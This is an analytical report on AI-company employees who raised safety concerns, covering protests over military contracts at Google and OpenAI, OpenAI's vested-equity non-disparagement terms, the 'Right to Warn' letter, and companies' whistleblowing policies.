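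The Reuters/Ipsos poll numbers are poor evidence that the public believed Coxon. The share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but if the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points. Even a real increase might have come from the hacking incidents or from the executives' own calls for a slowdown, which 69 percent of respondents said they had followed.

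Trust in the leaders of AI companies was also low before Coxon resigned. In August, for a survey of adults aged 18 to 34, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans whether they trusted nine industry figures to deal with AI responsibly. About 75 percent distrusted Amodei and 70 percent distrusted Altman, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). This distrust could make a critic of those leaders more believable, but it could equally make people suspicious of everyone who has worked for them.

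None of these polls asked whether people believe employees who leave. Pollsters tend to ask about executives, as in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026). Researchers could test this directly by showing similar groups the same warning and varying only its source, such as a current employee, an employee who had given up shares, or a professor with no ties to the industry. If they also varied the content, from a report of a skipped test to a forecast of extinction, they could see whether detail or sacrifice affects belief more.

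### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 Coxon repeated his warnings to the New York City Council. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. Asked about competition with China, Turner warned that American companies might be building an adversary at home by creating misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. The first three companies agreed to come only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, stayed away despite a subpoena, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

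The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know. She added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. She also said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

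Dwyer had a point, since no accepted method exists for calculating such a number. But she did not say what would count as an extremely strong case, or who would judge it. The lawmakers therefore had no measurement they could use to test either the former employee's prediction of disaster or the company's promise to prevent it.

The lawmakers also asked about OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers. According to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether the researchers were dismissed for sharing information, but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. Lying under oath is risky, but a witness who was not involved in the dismissals can truthfully say very little about them.

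Menin took the former employees seriously. Before the hearing, she said that whistleblowers were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" and deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). That gives them too much credit for the summer's incidents, since Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves disclosed the July break-in. Menin had announced her legislative proposals before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have prompted them, though Coxon's resignation may have helped to.

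The proposals included disclosure requirements, third-party approval for AI systems in the city and a "kill switch" run by the city. Another would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described this as a pilot of the first such incentive programme in the country. A reward could offset some of the shares and salary that an employee loses by speaking. It would also give companies a new reason to question a whistleblower's motives. That should matter less here, because the city would pay only after it had established a violation and collected a fine. Coxon probably would not qualify, having reported no violation, though someone with documents about a skipped test might.

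## What did staff protests over military work change?

Employees who object to military work have usually asked for something immediate, such as the end of a contract or a ban on particular uses. That makes it easier to tell whether they got what they wanted than it is for departing staff such as Jacob Coxon, who mostly warned about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018), and used it to analyse drone footage with AI. In March 2018, the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was a contractor on the project, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018). Press reports at the time valued the contract at about $9 million, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

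By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times reported that the software could help improve the targeting of drone strikes. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the military would not use it that way, according to Global News. The company called its work "non-offensive" and said most people had signed before it could explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Signatures still rose to nearly 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned in May, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

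On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The signers had asked for more than this. Google completed the existing contract and said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

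Google's AI principles affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

### How Google's pledge ended

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. But military customers can use Google's AI through its cloud services. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of the staff, argued that any involvement with militaries broke the company's principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to deny military users access to its technology and to create an internal body to prevent future military use, according to Engadget's *DeepMind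 workers urge Google to drop military contracts*.

Google answered that it complied with its principles and that Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that one signer called this statement "so specifically unspecific" that nobody could tell what it meant. Four employees said months later that leadership had given no meaningful response. Google had also fired dozens of staff that year for protesting Nimbus, which may have discouraged others from signing.

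On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with a promise to weigh a project's likely benefits against its risks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and cited global competition for leadership in AI as a reason. The DeepMind letter had relied on the old list, which let staff compare a contract with a named prohibition. Staff can't easily show that managers have broken the new promise.

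The pledge had lasted for six years and eight months. Project Maven continued without Google, and the software company Palantir now supplies a Maven system that helps military staff identify possible targets. The AI platform that the Pentagon launched for all its personnel in December 2025 ran on Google's Gemini model.

### The joint letter and the court brief

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about limits on how the military could use its models, not whether to work for the military. Platformer reported that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. In early 2026 the Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or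 fully autonomous weapons. The Department set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic still refused, the Department designated it a "supply-chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time, and their employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing to allow the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on 27 February, consistent with The Decoder's count of nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total then passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and was nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 Google AI employees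 also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on Gemini.

Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a court brief on 9 March, a few hours after Anthropic sued over its designation. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). They signed as individuals, not for their employers. A federal judge overturned the designation in late August, as the signers wanted, but Anthropic had also made its own case to the court, so it is unclear how much the brief contributed.

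### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and its surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. Legal experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* said existing law lets the government buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI.

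Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. On 2 March Sam Altman published a memo he had sent to staff, in which he promised stronger wording, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. He admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

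The new clause states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with purchased personal data, which closes the most obvious gap in the first version. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute. If an analyst searched a database for foreign suspects and also gathered information on thousands of Americans, the Department could argue that it had not monitored them deliberately.

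OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The contract wording OpenAI published does not include this assurance.

OpenAI published no change to the weapons clause, although the joint letter had covered both subjects. The clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would be impossible anyway, because its models would run in the cloud and such weapons need a model on the device.

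Outsiders can't confirm the final terms. Mills reported that, as of 3 March, the two sides had not formally signed the new language. Six months later, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept described a contract document, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI said it had rejected that language in a draft, and the Department said no active contract contained it. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. In the version signed on 27 February, the government had blacked out the whole passage under the same heading.

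### Google's classified contract

On 27 April the press published a letter from Google's AI staff urging Pichai to refuse any classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 600 employees signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that Google signed a classified agreement within hours. Some accounts give a later date for the agreement, probably because the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on 1 May.

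Google's published or reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's.

| Subject | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, 2 March | Google, 27 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Not intended for" mass surveillance, with no enforceable ban |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | No published change | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, with no enforceable ban |
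| Technical safeguards | OpenAI keeps control | No published change | Google must adjust them if the government asks |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that Google's contract lacked even the limited surveillance guarantee in OpenAI's. He cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

Google did not change course after the protest and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He says he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an oversight body. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who had not evaluated it when Google signed the deal. Turner resigned in June.

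René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned that month. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that he objected to both the military deals and Google's retreat from its climate goals. Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified military use, according to *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* (Financial Express). Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she opposed Google's contracts with both the US and Israeli militaries. Google does not appear to have changed the agreement in response to any of these departures.

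However, staff action may have delayed the deal. In March some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and the court brief added to their worry that the company might back out again. Google also reportedly stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review, so it still had some internal limits on military work.

### The case for military work

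OpenAI argues that the US military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has questioned whether rapid deployment leaves enough time for rigorous testing.

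Supporters also argue that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself. Fortune reported that Altman called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute shares part of this concern, though she is worried by the Pentagon's apparent wish for fewer safeguards. She told The Intercept that the state, not a private company, is ultimately responsible for decisions about targeting and limits on military AI.

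This is a strong argument against letting a company veto individual operations. It is weaker against a contract that excludes two uses in advance, since the government can reject those terms and buy from someone else. Whether the government should punish the company for offering them is a separate question, and OpenAI itself told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A company that takes part can also try to make military use safer. OpenAI said it would keep its own safeguards running and involve security-cleared researchers. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, hoping to calm the dispute. An employee who thinks the military will use AI anyway could reasonably prefer this to leaving the work to a less careful supplier. But taking part does not guarantee such influence. Google signed a contract to supply its models without securing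 enforceable limits.

### Did staff cause the changes?

On the five tests of cause, employees have a much stronger claim to the Maven decision than to OpenAI's new wording.

| Test | Google leaves Maven, 2018 | OpenAI revises its terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff ask for it? | Yes, though they wanted Google to cancel at once | Partly, since they opposed two uses and the revision dealt with one |
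| Did it come afterwards? | Yes, about two months after the letter became public | Yes, within days of the joint letter, but a week before the court brief |
| Did the company cite them? | Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for Google | OpenAI's statement does not mention the letter |
| Was another cause sufficient? | Probably not | Probably |
| Did it last? | Google's exit did, but its pledge ended in 2025 | Unclear, because the full contract is not public |

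Without the staff protest, Google would probably have renewed its Maven contract. It had accepted the work before most employees knew about it, and gave it up only after thousands of them objected. Google had few other reasons to leave in 2018. Outside academics and journalists also criticised the project, but no law required Google to stop, and its sales staff expected much more revenue if it continued.

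OpenAI faced a customer boycott, hostile press coverage and detailed legal criticism within a weekend. These were probably enough to force a revision without the staff letter. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about legal forms of surveillance. He did not say whether colleagues or outsiders had raised those questions. Altman sent his memo to employees before he published it, which suggests he wanted to reassure them. Staff therefore probably added to the pressure, but there is little evidence that they were decisive.

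The court brief could not have prompted the March revision, and Google's April contract fell short of what the joint letter asked for.

### Why staff had less leverage in 2026

Google's employees had three advantages in 2018: their skills were scarce, the contract was small, and their demand was specific. The first advantage had weakened by 2026. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced workers' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. A few leading researchers were still extremely valuable, so Turner concentrated on persuading Dean, whose departure he thought would hurt Google far more than losing 100 ordinary engineers. Dean signed the court brief but was still at Google when the company signed the contract. He had left by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure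 with the deal.

The second advantage had changed by more than the difference in contract values. OpenAI's 2025 defence contract was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), and Reuters reported the same ceiling for other leading AI companies. That is over 20 times the reported value of Maven, but still very little for a company of Google's size. The risk of refusing had grown most. Google lost a contract and some future business in 2018, but by 2026 it had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from military customers and their suppliers. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have other suppliers even if Google refused.

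Staff still had specific demands. The joint letter named two uses, the April letter asked Google to reject all classified work, and Turner's proposal was more detailed than anything the Maven protesters had asked for. These demands did not succeed, so being specific is not enough. Verification was also harder than it had been with Maven. Anyone could see whether Google had left that project, but employees can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network, so they would not know whether a limit on surveillance had worked even if Google had obtained one.

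Organising had also become harder by 2026. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 negotiations or the letter. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, roughly a quarter as many as the Maven letter, although Google's workforce had more than doubled between the two.

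Liguori later concluded that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS. Some of her colleagues in Britain had already turned to unions, and in April union members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, according to *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* in Engadget. They wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. They also asked Google to restore its 2018 pledge, according to *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* in Outlook Business.

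Talks with the company failed. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. If the unions win, Google will have to recognise them, but British law would require it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Staff would still need other means, such as a voluntary agreement, to gain a say over military customers.

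## What changed after OpenAI staff spoke out in 2024?

Safety researchers were leaving OpenAI in the spring of 2024, while Google DeepMind staff were petitioning against military contracts. The OpenAI researchers complained more about how the company treated safety research and the people who did it than about its customers. OpenAI withdrew its most notorious contract term within a week of the first press report about it. AI companies were much slower to give staff ways to report danger. OpenAI dissolved the research team at the centre of the dispute and does not appear to have re-created it.

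### The superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI created the superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over four years. Safety researchers cared about the promise because they run their experiments on the same scarce chips that product teams need.

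William Saunders left the team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, Zvi writes in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the departures. Daniel Kokotajlo left by mid-April, writing that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Zvi counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak.

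Sutskever's farewell was friendly. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, but on 17 May he accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had much more to do, but the company dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* attributed the dissolution to the resignations.

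On 28 May OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safeguards. The committee was not a substitute for a safety team with its own computing power. The board may have acted partly in response to Leike, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new flagship model.

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its 20 percent promise, because the company published neither its total computing power nor a method for counting. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023 and therefore owed the effort the use of 200. If it had 5,000 chips two years later, those 200 would be only 4 percent of its computing power. OpenAI could also have delayed most of the promised computing time until the fourth year without formally breaking the promise.

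### How OpenAI tied vested shares to silence

Leike could explain himself in public, but many former colleagues said nothing. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) attributed their silence to OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it, could lose all their vested shares.

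Silicon Valley companies often require confidentiality, and some pay departing staff extra for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI offered its departing staff nothing extra for this promise and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

Vox published the documents on 22 May. OpenAI's separation letter told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units (its term for shares). A release normally means giving up the right to sue, so an employee who read about this requirement on joining would not have expected a lifelong ban on criticism. In at least two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign the long and complex exit papers. When one person asked for another week, a company representative repeated the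 seven-day deadline. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned that he could not take part in future tender offers, the main way staff of private companies sell their shares. This threat was subtler and possibly more effective, because OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing away.

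OpenAI had also given itself broad powers over staff equity in the incorporation documents of the company that held it. It could reduce to zero the vested shares of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and decide who took part in tender offers. An employee who expected to criticise OpenAI therefore had reason to worry even after refusing to sign anything.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although the shares were most of his family's wealth. In a forum thread that simeon_c had started about compensating him, he wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He did not yet know what he would say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little. He was still bound by confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he was not completely free to speak.

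Another person in the thread thought a court would probably reject OpenAI's claim to the shares. That may well be right, but a departing employee could have found out only by risking the shares and paying for a lawsuit, so even an unenforceable clause could work as long as people were too frightened to test it.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and why

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's article. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

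The documents make these accounts hard to accept in full. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signatures do not prove that they understood the terms. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration supported a brief by 12 former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

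On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its standard exit papers. It removed the ban on criticising the company from those papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee. Senior staff were the most likely to have negotiated one, so some of the people who knew most may have remained bound.

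OpenAI at first kept its control over share sales. A spokesperson told Vox only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. In June OpenAI agreed to let current and former employees sell on the same terms.

The evidence is strong that staff caused this reversal. OpenAI had used the terms for about five years, and it released former staff from them six days after the terms became public. The press could not have exposed the terms without a former employee who refused to sign and others who supplied documents. Kwon addressed his apology to the "great people who have worked hard for us", and Vox's sources said the story had caused a firestorm inside the company.

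Altman said OpenAI had already been correcting its exit papers. If so, it might have removed the clause for future leavers anyway. But in his first apology, he asked worried former employees to contact him individually. The company did not say it would contact them itself and release them from the ban until after Vox published the documents. Public exposure therefore probably explains the general release, though perhaps not every change to the paperwork.

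### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than the public about their systems' dangers and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They added that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments supervised them effectively, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from doing so.

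Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Former OpenAI employees Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, even though the company had withdrawn its exit terms less than two weeks earlier. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

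The signers asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
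3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, but the signers limited it. They accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to take their concerns to the public. A company could object that this lets the employee judge whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. The signers could answer that if the company made that judgement, it could keep any danger secret by setting up a weak process and declaring that it worked.

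The letter contained no allegations about particular models or decisions, which confidentiality agreements might have forbidden. Kokotajlo was blunter in a New York Times interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' questions

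In July, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's employment and confidentiality agreements as well as its exit terms. They alleged that the contracts could have exposed staff to penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had required them to waive government whistleblower payments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Staff who sign such a waiver can still report a violation, but they lose much of the financial reason to take the risk.

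Luskin (2024) called OpenAI's contracts illegal in a press release for the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, and said the complaint asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This addressed only part of the complaint, because employees who were free to criticise the company in public could still have signed away a reward for helping the SEC. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

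Later that month five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its 20 percent promise and whether it would refrain from enforcing permanent bans on criticism. They also wanted it to drop other terms that could penalise critics, including exclusion from share sales.

Kwon replied at the end of July. He confirmed that OpenAI had ended the non-disparagement terms and its power to cancel vested shares, and pointed to the anonymous hotline. He wrote that OpenAI would still devote at least 20 percent of its computing power to safety over several years, but that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team.

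OpenAI had announced the 20 percent and the superalignment team as parts of the same project, so Kwon's reading is hard to reconcile with the original promise. His reading also made the promise much easier to keep, because it could now include computing power spent on stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, which any company selling a chatbot would have to pay for anyway. The senators obtained a written answer, but it did not state how much computing power the superalignment team had received.

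### What the companies have adopted

AI companies have published very little about the protections they offer. "None known" in the table means no known public commitment, although a private one may exist.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism about risks, no threat to vested shares | Adopted in May 2024, except for mutual clauses | Promised in October 2024 that no such clause would block safety concerns | None known | None known | None known |
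| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Anonymous line and freedom to contact regulators; staff decide what reaches the board; no independent body | Published policy for breaches of its own safety framework | Has a policy, unpublished in July 2025 | No published policy in July 2025 | Promises anonymous internal reporting and recognises reports to agencies; full policy unpublished in November 2025 |
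| 3. Freedom to raise concerns in public, trade secrets aside | Encourages internal debate; no general promise about public criticism | Partly, through the October 2024 promise | None known | None known | None known |
| 4. No retaliation for publishing secrets as a last resort | No, except where EU law protects it | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Anthropic's record on the first principle is also mixed. In July 2024 a co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's exit agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a similar promise to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which also said that people could disclose the existence of any such clause. The OpenAI scandal is the most likely cause of these changes, since it led people to ask other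 companies about their contracts.

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about how staff can report danger. It opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. OpenAI (2024) published its first Raising Concerns Policy that October, after the letter, the SEC complaint and the senators' questions. The effects of these three events cannot be separated.

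The version of the policy that OpenAI (2026) published on 12 January 2026 covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It therefore covers dangers that break no law. One of the signers' main complaints about ordinary whistleblower protection was that it leaves these out. Staff may report to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The company bans retaliation through dismissal or demotion, as well as subtler forms such as isolating a person who has raised a concern.

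OpenAI handles a warning about AI safety less formally than an allegation of misconduct. If an employee reports that a manager has broken company policy, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the company normally gives an update within 30 days. For a report that a model is too dangerous to release, OpenAI's compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

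The difference makes sense because researchers can honestly disagree about a model's risk without anyone having done wrong. But it means that OpenAI's policy only partly fulfills the second principle. The signers wanted a route to the board and to independent experts, but under the policy, company employees decide whether a safety concern reaches the board. The policy explicitly mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify hotline users, but outsiders have no obvious way to verify this.

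OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, citing national security as a reason. Under the policy, leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels are also misconduct. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim, reported by NPR, that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had broken "clear policies". However, the policy sets out no process for taking a concern to an outside safety organisation, so the researchers could not have learned from it how to do so properly.

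In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that explains how staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and bans retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because of this narrow scope. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is following the Responsible Scaling Policy, but that the Responsible Scaling Policy is too weak, would have no breach to report. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic privately described wider protections, including for people who report outside the company. Staff may be able to rely on those protections, but outsiders cannot assess them.

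Much less is public about the other companies. None of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a whistleblowing policy by July 2025, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German organisation that supports whistleblowers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI reported that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to its own employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI published its policy even though it also applies mainly to its own personnel, and people deciding whether to join xAI might want to read xAI's policy. When the Future of Life Institute repeated the survey in November 2025, Google DeepMind took part but Meta did not.

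AIWI evaluated the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with a group of experts and sent OpenAI its findings, so when it later ranked the policy above those of competitors, it was partly judging changes it had requested. It was also comparing OpenAI with companies that have published only part of a policy or nothing at all. A good score for a written policy is weak evidence of whether people use the reporting channel or what happens to them afterwards.

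SB 53 probably explains the recent improvements better than the letter does. Its requirement for an anonymous internal channel took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its whistleblower policy a few weeks before that date, and OpenAI revised its own less than two weeks after it. OpenAI names the law in its policy. Drew also suggested, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, that OpenAI's update could put pressure on other companies. The letter's signers may still have had an indirect influence, since groups that campaigned for published policies cited it, but companies did the most where a legal requirement was about to take effect.

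### Why the exit terms were easier to change

OpenAI gave up very little by abandoning the exit terms. By its own account it had never used the power to cancel vested shares, and a court might not have upheld it. Altman and his colleagues could end the terms by changing a standard document and writing to former staff. Keeping them would have done the company more harm, because most employees held shares and few would have wanted to work for an employer that might take them back. Engineers with no interest in AI safety had the same reason to object as Leike's team.

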